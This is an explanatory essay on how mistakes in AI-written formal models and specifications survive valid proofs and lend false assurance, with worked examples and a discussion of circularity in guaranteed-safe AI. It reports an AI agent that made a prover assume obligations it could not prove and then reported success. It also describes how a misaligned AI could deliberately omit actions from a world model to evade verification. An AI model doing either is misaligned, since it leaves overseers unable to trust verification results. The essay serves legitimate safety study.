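# Error laundering when AI systems build the formal models used to verify AI

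## Formal models, proofs and what a proof leaves unproved

Error laundering occurs when a mistake in an AI-written formal model passes through a valid proof into a claim that carries the proof's authority. It can arise wherever people rely on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish how a system will behave. Engineers have applied formal verification to compilers and operating-system kernels for years. Some AI researchers now want to apply it to AI systems, with language models doing much of the writing.

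A proof can only be about mathematical objects, and a power grid or a deployed chatbot is not one. Someone first has to write a mathematical description of the system, and the proof is then about that description.

### What a verifier establishes

A formal model is a mathematical description of a system, precise enough for a machine to reason about. Suppose an AI system controls the inlet valve of a 100-litre water tank. Once a minute it reads the level, and if the reading is 90 litres or more, it keeps the valve shut for the next minute. A formal model might specify that the tank starts empty, that water enters only while the valve is open, and that at most 8 litres enter in any minute.

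A safety specification states mathematically which outcomes are acceptable. For the tank, the specification is that the level never exceeds 100 litres. The verifier is the program that checks whether the formal model satisfies the specification. In the tank model, the valve opens only after a reading below 90 litres, so any minute with the valve open ends with the level below 98. The level does not rise while the valve is shut, so it always stays below 98 and the model satisfies the specification.

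Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose the same arrangement for AI in general. Their formal model is a world model, which describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. Under their definition, the verifier guarantees only that the AI system satisfies the specification "with respect to the world model".

Logicians write the verified statement as $M \models \varphi$, "the formal model $M$ satisfies the specification $\varphi$". For a specification like the tank's, this compares two sets. Write $B(M)$ for the behaviours that $M$ permits and $A(\varphi)$ for the behaviours that $\varphi$ accepts; then $M \models \varphi$ means that $B(M)$ lies inside $A(\varphi)$. The owner of the tank wants to know something else, namely that everything the real tank $S$ can do lies inside the set $I$ of outcomes that people would actually accept. Getting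 from one to the other takes a chain:

$$B(S) \subseteq B(M) \subseteq A(\varphi) \subseteq I$$

The proof establishes only the middle link. The left link holds if the formal model covers everything the real system does, and the right link holds if the specification accepts only what people meant to accept. If the real valve lets in 12 litres a minute, a reading of 89 can lead to a level of 101 and an overflow, even though the two-line proof is still valid.

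If the left-hand link holds for a formal model, the model is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows every behaviour the real system can show, and perhaps more. The figure of 8 litres a minute is a sound overapproximation if the real valve never passes more than 6. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for conservative overapproximation where feasible. The drawback is false alarms, as Donaldson (2026) notes in a survey of his career in verification and testing. With a formal model that allowed 15 litres a minute, the verifier would warn of an overflow that can never happen in the real tank. Someone also still has to check the real valve to find out whether 8 litres is a safe overestimate.

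A guarantee can also account for the probability that the world model is wrong. In a simple example from Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a property proved over $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37 percent. The value of $\epsilon$ also has to come from outside the proof.

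### Why an untrusted author can produce a trustworthy proof

Finding a proof can take years of skilled work. The seL4 operating-system kernel has 8,700 lines of code, and Donaldson cites about 165,000 lines of proof for it. Checking a finished proof is mechanical. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives an example small enough to follow by hand. There are two yes-or-no facts, *x* and *y*, and four conditions:

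1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

The claim is that nothing can meet all four conditions at once. In a security analysis, a claim of this form may mean that no attack path exists. The proof adds two lines, each citing the earlier lines it depends on. Line 5 states that *x* is true, citing lines 1 and 2. If *x* were false, line 1 would require *y* to be true, which would violate line 2. Line 6 states a contradiction, citing lines 5, 3 and 4. Since *x* is true, line 3 requires *y* to be true, which violates line 4.

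The checker looks up the cited lines, carries out the small deduction and accepts or rejects the step. It does this the same way whether a professor or a language model came up with lines 5 and 6. A program that does only this, with no searching, can be short enough for people to examine closely, or even for the program itself to be verified.

Large proof systems work the same way. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant, meaning software for writing proofs that a machine can check. Its core is a minimal kernel that only checks proofs, so a bug in the complex tools that search for proofs does not threaten the soundness of the result. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) liken such a proof to a certificate in cryptography, which one party produces and another can check efficiently. This is why Donaldson thinks language models suit the work so well. A hallucinated proof wastes time and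 computing power, but the checker will reject it if the checker works correctly.

Suppose that whoever translated the real network into the four conditions added line 4 by mistake. The other three conditions are satisfied when *x* and *y* are both true, so an attack exists. The checker still receives the same four lines and accepts the same proof, which is valid under its rules. It has no access to the network that the lines are supposed to describe.

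A machine can find a bad step in a proof because the step conflicts with other lines of the proof, but a bad line in a formal model conflicts with the system being modelled, which isn't in the text the machine checks. The same problem applies to the specification. Lean's reference manual separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and Lean can settle only whether the proof is valid. A person can check the meaning by reading the statement carefully, though *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) points out that formal statements are hard to read too.

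### What lies outside the proof

The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to apply to the real system. For the tank, it includes the level sensor and the figure of 8 litres. For software, the list is longer. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) describes having AI agents write and verify security software at the German firm secunet, and lists what the proofs assumed. The specification had to match the published standard. The random-number source, which was outside the verified code, had to work. The unverified compiler had to translate the code correctly.

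Bugs do turn up in the parts of a system that a proof doesn't cover. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library with machine-checked proofs that decompression exactly reverses compression. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, published on kirancodes.me, describes an experiment in which a Claude agent put the code through more than 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified application code. It found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting software on which every Lean program runs, and a crash in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which had no proofs. This is a good result for verification, because the proofs held for the code they covered.

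Conformance means that a system satisfies a given formal statement, which a machine can often check. Fidelity means that a formal statement or formal model expresses what its author intended, or matches the real system. No proof inside the formal model can settle whether it does. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, illustrate the difference with sorting. Someone asks for a program that sorts a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list conforms, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification lacks fidelity because it doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input.

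Fidelity errors often occur during translation. In autoformalization, an AI translates ordinary language into a formal language. For example, it might translate "every request must be followed by an acknowledgment" into a formula of temporal logic (logic with operators such as "always" and "eventually") that reads "always, if there is a request, then eventually there is an acknowledgment". The person or language model that writes the formal version is called the formalizer. Amster and colleagues stress that the verifier receives only the formal version.

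Even when the translation is faithful, a proof can be vacuous, meaning that it is valid but constrains nothing, for example because its condition can never arise. The classic example, used in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), is the formula stating that every request is eventually acknowledged. If no one ever makes a request in the formal model, the formula is true and the verifier reports success. One test for vacuity is to check whether replacing part of the formula with any other statement can change the verdict. Here, "eventually there is an acknowledgment" could be replaced with "eventually two plus two is five", and the formula would still pass.

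A specification can also rule out some wrong results but be too weak to be useful. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only a result of zero or more. Code that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 meets that specification. A proof that the code meets it rules out negative results, so it isn't strictly vacuous, but it is of little use for checking that the code finds the maximum.

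### Error laundering and the faults it resembles

In error laundering, an AI formalizer makes a fidelity error, but the proof that follows is valid, the checker correctly accepts it, and the people downstream read "verified". The comparison with money laundering fits because the origin of the mistake is hidden. Someone who reads the water tank's certificate learns that the level stays below 98 litres, but may never learn that a language model guessed the flow rate. When the real system violates the certified requirement, the result is false assurance.

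*Fyan* (2026) describes a system in which people and AI turn whole documents into formal mathematics, and explains how errors can be laundered as the library grows. A false alarm about a translated statement leads only to another round of translation. If the review misses a real discrepancy, the system freezes the altered statement and proves it, and later work imports it. No later check re-examines the statement, and every proof built on it certifies a theorem other than the one in the document.

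One of the secunet cases is similar but distinct. An AI agent writing the SSH protocol, which secures remote logins, swapped two fields in the formula for deriving encryption keys. Every proof succeeded and the opening handshake worked, but the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. Philipp explains that the proofs for that module covered only run-time errors such as overflow, and that nobody had specified the order of the fields. The proofs therefore contained no false statement about the keys. They would have lent the error credibility only if someone had made the easy mistake of taking "verified SSH" to mean that the keys were right.

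Three other faults can also leave people with a false belief about a verified system, and they need different remedies.

The proof checker may have a bug. Lean's release notes for version 4.34.0 (2026) list three ways to make the system accept a proof of "False", a contradiction from which any statement follows. Each required deliberately constructed input. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found them with the company's internal language models, and Lean's developers fixed all three. Philipp also found soundness defects in three proof checkers and five solvers (programs that search for answers to logical problems). Running several independently written checkers helps, though an outside checker called nanoda also accepted one of the bogus Lean proofs.

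A proof step may also be wrong. Proof checkers are designed to catch this, so the practical worry is that an author will avoid the check. In the secunet project, an agent that could not prove some obligations told the prover to assume them, then reported success. A human reviewer caught it. Such evasions leave traces in the text. In Lean, one command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including the placeholder that marks an unfinished proof.

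Finally, someone may change the system after it has been verified. The proof then applies to a version that is no longer in use, and verifying the new one can take a lot of work. After the seL4 developers added one feature to their kernel, re-verification took around a person-year, according to figures that Donaldson cites.

Better proof checkers and stricter version control do not catch fidelity errors. Ten more checkers would all correctly accept the tank proof. The strictest procedure in Lean's manual for checking proofs from untrusted sources uses sandboxing and several kernels, but it still assumes that the file stating the theorem contains no human error or misleading presentation.

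This has become pressing because AI now writes formal proofs at a scale no human team can read. In Philipp's verification pipeline, a human reviews the specifications but not the generated code or proofs. The system then freezes the specifications so that the AI agents cannot weaken them, but this also preserves any errors they contain. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 programme thesis of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), that as proof search scales up, the trusted base "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Language models can draft those too. Donaldson, who is otherwise enthusiastic about AI-written proofs, urges special care before letting an AI work on both the specification and the proof.

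## How a mistake in a formal model survives a correct proof

Real valves take time to close, and a formal model of a water tank has to include that time. Suppose the 100-litre tank now fills at up to 10 litres a minute and nothing flows out. An AI controller reads the level once a minute and orders the valve to close at the first reading of 75 litres or more.

According to the valve's manual, the control unit responds to an order within 1 minute, and the valve is fully closed 3 minutes after the order. A language model picks the wrong line from the manual and writes into the formal model that the valve closes within 1 minute.

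### From the manual to the certificate

Everything after that goes right. The last reading before the order was below 75 litres. At most 10 litres entered before the next reading, so the level was below 85 when the controller gave the order. More water enters while the valve closes. If closing takes at most $c$ minutes, then

$$\text{highest level} < 75 + 10 + 10c$$

With $c = 1$ the level stays below 95, and the verifier correctly accepts the proof. The certificate states that the controller keeps the level below 95 litres in this formal model. An engineer shortens that to "formally verified against overflow" in a report to the owner. The shortened phrase mentions neither the closing time nor the fact that a language model took it from a manual.

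With the real value, $c = 3$, the level can approach 115 litres. If water enters at the full rate throughout, the tank overflows every time, because the controller gives the order at 75 litres or more and another 30 litres follow. But at 6 litres a minute, the level never gets above 99. An engineer who tests the tank when the water pressure is low will see it work and may trust the certificate more.

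Of the inclusions in the previous section, $B(S) \subseteq B(M)$ is the one that fails, because the real tank can do things that the formal model does not allow.

The mistake also made the proof possible. If the language model had written 3 minutes, the verifier would have rejected the controller and perhaps returned a counterexample, such as an order at 84 litres and a final level of 114. Someone would then have lowered the threshold to 60 litres, which is safe with the slow valve. If it had erred in the other direction and written 10 minutes, the proof would also have failed, and someone would probably have checked the manual again. People investigate failed proofs much more readily than successful ones, so mistakes that make a system look safer than it is are more likely to survive. The problem gets worse if an AI agent is allowed to keep revising the formal model until the proof succeeds.

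### Putting a probability on the formal model

One response is to include the chance that the formal model is wrong in the guarantee, as Dalrymple and colleagues do with the bound $(1-\epsilon)^n$, where $\epsilon$ is the chance of error per step and $n$ is the number of steps. If $\epsilon$ is 0.001, the bound falls to about 37 percent after 1,000 steps, which take less than 17 hours at one step a minute. Keeping the bound at 99 percent over the same period would require an $\epsilon$ of about 0.00001.

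Multiplying the probabilities this way requires $\epsilon$ to limit the chance of an error at each step given no earlier error. If we know only that each step, taken by itself, has an error chance of at most 0.001, the errors could be spread so that every run of 1,000 steps contains exactly one. The guaranteed probability of an error-free run would then be $1 - n\epsilon$, which is zero.

The formal model has the wrong closing time for the valve from the start, and the error matters every time the valve closes. Treating it as a small risk that arises anew each minute therefore doesn't work very well. It makes more sense to ask how likely the closing time is to be wrong at all.

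Either way, the probability has to come from outside the formal model, and not from the language model that misread the manual. If that language model estimates that its formal model is 99.9 percent reliable, a result calculated from the estimate will be worthless even though the arithmetic is correct. Timing the valve a few dozen times would be a better way to start estimating the probability.

### Eight ways to certify a requirement falsely

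A proof can mislead even when no number in it is wrong. *FCP* (Shashank, 2026) proposes the Formal Context Protocol, a procedure for checking AI-written work against the request that prompted it. The protocol starts from proofs of the form $M \models (A \Rightarrow \varphi)$, meaning that the system $M$ has the property $\varphi$ as long as the assumptions $A$ about its surroundings hold. The paper lists eight situations in which such a proof falsely certifies that a requirement is met. Some examples below come from the paper, and others use the tank.

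1. The requirement never comes into play, or the assumptions alone make it true. Suppose that an alarm must sound within a minute if the level passes 95 litres. In the formal model with the fast valve, the level never reaches 95, so the alarm rule holds even if nobody has connected the alarm.
2. The assumptions restrict the system itself, when they should restrict only its surroundings. If a formalizer assumes that the controller always orders the valve shut on time, the proof skips every case in which a faulty controller fails to do so.
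3. The formal statement differs from what the author of the requirement meant. A gift card has a $500 cap, and a load of $100 or more earns a $5 bonus. The program must refuse a load that would take the card over the cap. Read literally, the rule allows a load of $495.01 onto an empty card. A formalizer who counts the bonus toward the cap will certify a program that refuses it.
4. The requirements contradict each other. A shop wants free shipping from $50, and it also wants the total never to fall when a customer adds an item. With shipping, a $49.99 cart costs $54.98, while a $50.00 cart costs $50.00. No program can obey both rules, but if the formalizer quietly weakens one of them, a proof can go through and the shop may believe that it has both.
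5. The request leaves a result open. A 10 percent discount on a 5-cent purchase gives 4.5 cents, and "round to the nearest cent" allows either 4 or 5. A proof of correct rounding will go through for both, including the one that the shop did not want.
6. The properties are too weak to notice a change in the system. A controller that never opens the valve keeps the tank below 100 litres. If the specification contains nothing else, the verifier will accept it, and the owner will have no water.
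7. The rule holds only because some component that nobody can inspect behaves well. Suppose that a shop's AI assistant must not pay a refund without the customer's confirmation, and that the code around the language model carries out whatever refund it proposes. A proof that assumes a well-behaved language model will certify the rule. When Shashank let the language model's output be anything at all, the solver's first attack on such an assistant was a $406 refund in the opening turn.
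8. The verifier is wrong, or the formal model of the system is. A formal model may treat a counter as an ordinary whole number, while the counter in the real device goes from 255 back to 0.

How to classify the valve mistake depends on where the engineers draw the boundary of the system. If the valve belongs to the system, the formal model of the system is wrong. If it belongs to the surroundings, the formalizer has written an assumption that differs in meaning from the manual. Someone comparing the formal model with the manual would catch a misreading. But if the manual were out of date, the two would match and the tank would still overflow.

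Shashank gives a mechanical test for every situation except a difference in meaning. A program can find that two readings of the gift-card rule give different results for a $495.01 load, but only the person who wrote the rule can say which reading is right.

Some of the assumptions that cause trouble look sensible. In one of Shashank's hardware tests, the documentation for a queue included an instruction not to add items while the queue was full. The AI formalizer turned this instruction into an assumption, which meant that two of its properties could never be triggered. The assumption concerned the queue's surroundings, so a check that looks only for assumptions restricting the system would not flag it.

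### Contradictory assumptions

Contradictory requirements make a correct system impossible, whereas contradictory assumptions make every statement provable. Suppose the language model had copied both durations from the manual without noticing that they described different things. The formal model would then include the assumptions that closing takes at most 1 minute and that it takes 3 minutes.

Call the first statement $P$. The second implies that $P$ is false. Since $P$ is true, "$P$, or the tank never overflows" is true too. But $P$ is also false, so the other half must be true, and the tank never overflows. The same two steps prove that the tank overflows every day.

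No behaviour satisfies both statements, so $B(M)$ is empty, and the empty set is a subset of every set. Similarly, Shashank's definition of a correct system requires the property to hold at every moment up to which the assumptions have held, so if no behaviour ever meets the assumptions, there is nothing to check.

A reader would probably notice a contradiction between two lines about one valve. In a formal model with hundreds of assumptions, a contradiction may follow only from several of them together. A verifier that derives its proof from the contradiction will still report success, unless someone has also asked it to check that the assumptions can all be true at once.

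### The Wi-Fi handshake

Two cases from before AI systems built formal models show how such gaps arise in work by careful experts. The first concerns WPA2, a security protocol for Wi-Fi. When a laptop joins a network, it and the access point agree on an encryption key by exchanging four messages, known as the four-way handshake. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) gave a formal proof of correctness for the standard behind WPA2, including the handshake. According to its abstract, the proof holds for "a variety of failure recovery strategies" and other implementation options.

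Twelve years later, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke the protocol without guessing the network's password. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) explains how the attack works. When the laptop receives the third message, it installs the key and sets a counter to zero. It then encrypts each piece of data with the key and the counter's current value, increasing the counter each time. The encryption is safe only if the same key is never used with the same counter value twice.

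The laptop confirms the installation with the fourth message. If the access point doesn't receive it, the access point sends the third message again in case the laptop missed it. The laptop then reinstalls the same key and sets the counter back to zero. An attacker in the middle can trigger this by blocking the fourth message and passing on the repeated third one. The laptop starts reusing counter values, and the attacker can decrypt traffic and replay messages. WPA2 allows three encryption schemes, and with two of them the attacker can also forge messages, in one direction with TKIP and in both directions with GCMP.

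Nobody found a bad step in the 2005 proof by He and colleagues. *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, a reply from the formal verification company Galois, says that the original security proofs still stand because they never covered the behaviour that the attack exploits. Galois describes this limit as intentional. Readers of the 2005 abstract could still have taken "failure recovery" to include resending a lost message, which is the step the attack uses. Galois also says that people who finish a proof worry that the exact result will not interest anyone, so they are tempted to write that they "have proved this protocol secure".

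This is only partly a case of error laundering, because the fault lay more in what people assumed the proof covered than in a false statement in the formal model. The effect on Wi-Fi users was much the same as if the model had been wrong.

Vanhoef and Piessens argued only informally that their countermeasures would work, and the standards body IEEE adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 the two researchers found new variants of the attack that got around both. Cremers and colleagues then built the first formal model of WPA2 detailed enough to show the attacks. It included resent messages and a power-saving mode that looks irrelevant to security but gives an attacker another method of attack.

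Cremers and colleagues also had to drop a traditional assumption called perfect cryptography, under which an attacker can't decrypt anything without the key. Reusing a counter value does no harm under that assumption, so a formal model that includes it can't show this kind of attack, however long the verifier runs. Once they let the attacker exploit the reuse, their formal model reproduced the attacks, and they could prove that certain countermeasures stop them.

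### Bugs around verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several machines that have to behave like one, even when messages get lost or a machine crashes. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, all research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They read the code, tested it with faults such as duplicated network packets and failed disk operations, and found 16 bugs.

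None of the bugs the team found was in the protocols, the complex rules by which the machines reach agreement, although the team searched for more than eight months and looked for protocol bugs in particular. Users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs in a single year in four comparable systems without proofs. Three verified systems is a small sample, but the result is good evidence that the proofs prevented bugs in the parts of the systems they covered.

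Eleven of the bugs were in what Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi's server, for instance, relied on a single call to the operating system to return a client's whole request. When the operating system returned only part of it, the server crashed. Chapar used algorithms designed for a reliable network but sent its updates over UDP, which can lose packets or deliver them twice, so an old update could arrive again and overwrite a newer one. Chapar's developers replied that their guarantee holds if communication behaves as their formal semantics require. That is true, but communication over UDP does not always behave that way.

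Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's server was supposed to carry out each request exactly once, even if the client resent it after getting no answer. The code did this, but the specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to turn off this protection, and the program still passed verification. They then combined the specification with that of a simple counter and proved that after one operation the counter could show any value.

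The other specification bug was in a Chapar example about sharing photos. A user uploads a photo and then posts the word "Uploaded", and anyone who can see the post should also be able to see the photo. The check was meant to test whether the photo was there, but it tested whether the post was non-empty. It could never fail, because the program had just established that the post read "Uploaded".

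The remaining three bugs were in the verification tools. In the worst of them, the tool that managed IronFleet's verification stopped reading the verifier's output after the first message, so it missed a later message that the prover had crashed. As a result, it reported success for any program, including one that asserted "false". The prover was crashing because the developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries. The core of the verifier, which does the reasoning about proofs, was not at fault.

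These mistakes were in the code where verified and unverified parts meet, typically a few hundred lines. The tests that Fonseca and colleagues built for this code detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

### What AI authorship adds

Human experts made all of these mistakes, so AI authorship did not create the problem, but it does weaken some of the protections that people have relied on. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the clean record of the verified protocols to redundancy. For a verified part to fail, the developers must make one mistake in the code and another in the specification or the verifier that hides it. That is unlikely if the two mistakes have separate causes. But Shashank points out that when one language model writes both the code and the specification, a single misreading of the request can produce a fault and a check that accepts it.

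Volume is also a problem. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, guesses that if AI has multiplied the world's software by 10, it has multiplied "formally verified software" by perhaps 1,000. He mentions one project for which Claude wrote a billion lines in the proof language Rocq, about 6,000 times the length of the seL4 proof. If a sound checker accepts those lines, people don't have to read most of them, but they still have to read the definitions and the formal models, which Keles counts among the parts that are hard to verify.

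Keles also describes what people used to rely on instead of reading them. When researchers announced a verified compiler or operating-system kernel, others assumed the researchers had not proved something trivial, because the work was slow and their reputations depended on it. These systems still had bugs, even though reviewers examined them closely and other teams built on them. Experts also studied the Wi-Fi handshake, yet twelve years passed between the proof and the attack. If a language model produces a formal model overnight for one company's water tank, a second person may never read it.

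A language model's fluency makes its mistakes harder for a reader to spot. A human formalizer who is unsure about a valve will often leave a sign, such as a missing case or a comment asking someone to check. A language model's "closes within 1 minute" can look the same whether it comes from the right line of the manual, the wrong line or no line at all. Correct syntax is little help in telling these apart. In Shashank's hardware study, all 98 AI-written formalizations were well formed, but fewer than half matched the intended meaning.

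It is also harder to question the author when a language model wrote the formal model. When Fonseca and colleagues reported the gap in IronFleet's specification, the developers answered that they had known about it and understood the guarantee differently, and they added a comment to the code. Later users could learn from that exchange what the specification was supposed to mean. If an engineer asks a language model why it wrote 1 minute, it will give an answer. But unless someone kept a record of the original session, that answer is new text, possibly from a different version of the language model, and it may be a plausible justification for a number that came from the wrong line.

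## The circularity objection to guaranteed-safe AI, and the replies

Dalrymple and colleagues coined the term "guaranteed-safe AI" for their family of proposals for proving AI systems safe relative to a world model. An AI system's output would have to pass a verifier before it could affect the world. Writing an accurate world model of a power grid or a hospital is an enormous job, and the obvious candidate to do it is another AI system. This raises the objection that the approach is circular, because people would be relying on AI to find out whether they can rely on AI.

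The charge can mean several different things, and the replies to it work better against some than others.

### Who writes the world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

- **Level 0:** There is no world model. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the design of the AI system.
- **Level 1:** The world model is a trained black-box simulator, which predicts outcomes in a way that people can't inspect.
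- **Level 2:** A machine-learned system generates many candidate descriptions of what causes what, and with what probability. People can test it by checking whether it takes human-written scientific models seriously enough.
- **Level 3:** Human experts have fully audited the causal descriptions, which AI may have helped to write.
- **Level 4:** A proof shows that the world model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. It may leave out detail, but it excludes nothing that physics allows.
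- **Level 5:** There is again no world model, this time because the specification has to hold in every possible world. A tank controller could meet a rule against ordering the valve open and shut at the same moment, whatever the plumbing does.

A language model can write a world model as a probabilistic program, which makes random choices as it runs, so running it many times shows how likely each outcome is. Dalrymple and colleagues place such programs at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly someone audits them. An expert's audit can therefore raise a program from level 2 to level 3 without any change to its code.

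They place hand-written world models at level 4 or 5, and think writing by hand gives people the best understanding of the assumptions. But they doubt that people can write accurate enough models for AI systems that deal with human users, the world economy or fragile ecosystems, and say a machine has to produce the world model in those cases. AI would therefore write the models of the most complicated systems, which are also the hardest models to audit.

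Specifications have their own scale, from 0 to 7. At level 5, the specification consists of parts "synthesised by AI", and people have audited every part. This ranks above a hand-written specification that covers a few narrow properties, and just below a hand-written one that covers safety comprehensively. An audit of the parts can still miss a fault in how they combine. For example, the shop's two rules in the previous section, on free shipping and on totals that never fall, each look fine alone but conflict with each other.

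### A regress of verifiers

A proof that the formal model of the tank matches the real tank would need a second, more detailed formal model, perhaps of the valve's motor and gears, and someone would have to write and justify that model too. Roman Yampolskiy's *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) describes a similar regress for proof checkers. Trust in a proof depends on trust in its verifier, which needs a verifier of its own, and so on forever.

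The regress isn't fatal, because measurement can justify a formal model as well as another proof can. For example, a person can time the valve with a stopwatch. Measurement doesn't bring certainty, but Yampolskiy himself concludes that confidence can keep rising without ever reaching 100 percent, and engineers routinely work with less than certainty. The regress also has little to do with AI, since it would arise even if human experts had written every line of the model.

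*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) presents a harder version, in which the AI system can modify itself. It builds on Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given non-trivial behavioural property. For the same reason, no program can correctly decide whether each possible self-modification preserves safety. An AI overseer of the same kind would need its own overseer, which would face the same problem, and some unsafe modification will always get past an overseer weaker than the system.

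A gatekeeper doesn't have to decide every case, though. Rice's theorem still allows it to reject every modification that comes without a proof, including many safe ones. The theorem about weaker overseers is more worrying for a person who audits a formal model, because the auditor can't ask for a proof of the model's fidelity. But that theorem proves only that some way to evade the overseer exists, and the AI would still have to find it, by chance or by searching.

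### The same honest mistake twice

Suppose one language model both designs the tank's controller and writes the formal model, and it reads the wrong line of the manual both times. The formal model is then wrong exactly where the controller is unsafe.

Suppose the language model misreads the manual in 5 percent of projects. If a separate designer makes the same mistake independently and equally often, the two mistakes coincide in 0.25 percent of projects. If a single misreading causes both mistakes, they coincide in 5 percent, and the proof has removed none of the risk.

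This objection assumes only that the AI writing the formal model sometimes makes mistakes, and that these tend to fall where the system being verified also makes mistakes and where reviewers don't notice. It doesn't require dishonesty or superhuman ability, so it applies to ordinary language models writing formal models. How much the mistakes overlap is an empirical question.

Training can also create an overlap between a world model's author and a controller that otherwise have nothing in common. In David Dalrymple's original 2024 thesis for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, a training loop adjusts a neural network until a proof certifies it relative to the world model. The loop can also train on the verifier's counterexamples, but the verifier produces none for behaviour that is safe in the world model and dangerous in reality.

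If the training also rewards a fuller tank, it will push the controller towards the highest threshold the formal model allows. In the formal model, the valve closes in 1 minute and at most 20 more litres can flow in, so that threshold is 80 litres. The real valve takes 3 minutes to close, so the level could approach 120. A human-written formal model with the same error would lead to the same controller.

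### An author with its own aims

A misaligned AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. If such a system builds the formal model, it might deliberately leave out an action that it or a copy of it plans to take later. The verifier would then certify a controller that can take the action, because the action isn't in the model.

In its most literal form, the objection is that people want the guarantee because they can't assume the AI will behave well, but the guarantee holds only if an AI behaved well when it wrote the formal model. Measuring that AI's usual error rate doesn't help much, since it could be accurate everywhere except in one place.

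It also needs the most premises. The author must have a reason to deceive, understand which omission will matter, and get it past the reviewers. The author must also have some connection to the system under the guarantee, or at least share its aims. A language model that writes a formal model of a stranger's water tank may have no such connection.

Tegmark and Omohundro point out in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that people can check a proof whether or not the AI that produced it is aligned. But checking the proof doesn't help if a misaligned AI wrote the formal model.

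### When a weaker checker is enough

Using AI to build a guarantee about AI can be bootstrapping rather than a vicious circle. People bootstrap when they start with a small part that they have independent reason to trust and use it to check something larger. The reasoning is viciously circular only if two claims support each other and nothing else supports either of them.

Proof checking is the best example, since a short program can check the work of a far more capable AI. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on the same approach, Tegmark says the checker is 300 lines of Python code.

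Only some parts of a formal model have this advantage. A reader can compare "the valve closes within 1 minute" with the manual or with the valve. If the model leaves out a second pipe into the tank, the reader has no line to check and will notice the omission only if they already know about the pipe. Bootstrapping therefore works for the parts of a formal model that people can read and measure for themselves, but much less well for what the model omits.

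Dalrymple and colleagues also propose to safeguard the AI that searches for proofs by limiting what it knows. It would interact only with a theorem prover and learn only from mathematics and computer science, so it would have little knowledge it could use to seek power. An AI that writes world models can't be limited in this way, because it has to know about valves to describe a tank and about people to describe a hospital.

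Their plan for training such a prover also shows how easily real circularity can arise. One AI translates informal mathematics into formal statements, and another tries to prove them. The system treats a translation as correct and learns from it if the proof succeeds and the formal statement helps to prove other results, as its informal counterpart does. The loop starts from some translations that people have verified, and the usefulness test will filter out many bad translations.

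The method seems reasonable for training a translator. But a wrong translation may be easier to prove than the right one, and it would be circular to treat a successful proof as evidence that a particular safety specification means what its author intended.

### Whether people can still do the modelling

Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed-safe AI, accepts that AI will speed up proofs but argues that the biggest obstacles come earlier, in modelling the world precisely enough and measuring its starting state. One application that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest is a machine that makes DNA and rejects sequences that could harm people. Dickson says that predicting the harm precisely would require simulating a virus in a whole human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one stripped-down cell for 20 minutes.

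Human experts have already spent decades on such problems, so Dickson doubts that AI at their level would make a decisive difference soon, and expects that only superintelligence might, which would be too late. This makes the circularity worse, because experts might be unable to audit a formal model that only a more capable AI could write. People would then have to trust the AI before they had the guarantee that was supposed to justify that trust.

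Ammann replies that people should not fully automate world modelling, because that would expose them to the AI's mistakes and to scheming, meaning deliberate deception by an AI that pursues its own goals. Ammann would rather have narrow AI systems help human experts write the formal models in a modelling language designed for the purpose, and keep the models open to human audit. This is a good reply to the worry that a misaligned AI might write the models, if the experts can follow what the AI writes. Dickson argues that they may not be able to for the most serious threats.

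Ammann also argues that a formal model can be useful without being precise, as long as it is a sound overapproximation. For example, to establish that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to check that none of its proteins could get it into a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it would take much less modelling than simulating a human body.

This reduces what people have to audit, but someone still has to decide what the overapproximation must cover. Dickson mentions that a DNA sequence could also do harm if someone inserted it directly into human cells with a gene-editing tool. A formal model could include every way for a virus to enter a cell and still omit this route. If an AI decided what the model should cover, the question of authorship arises again for that decision.

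In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says he likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it. He argues, among other things, that the weights of a large neural network, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are far too complicated to reason about. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that guaranteed-safe AI aims to prove that the network's outputs are acceptable in a world model, without having to explain the network.

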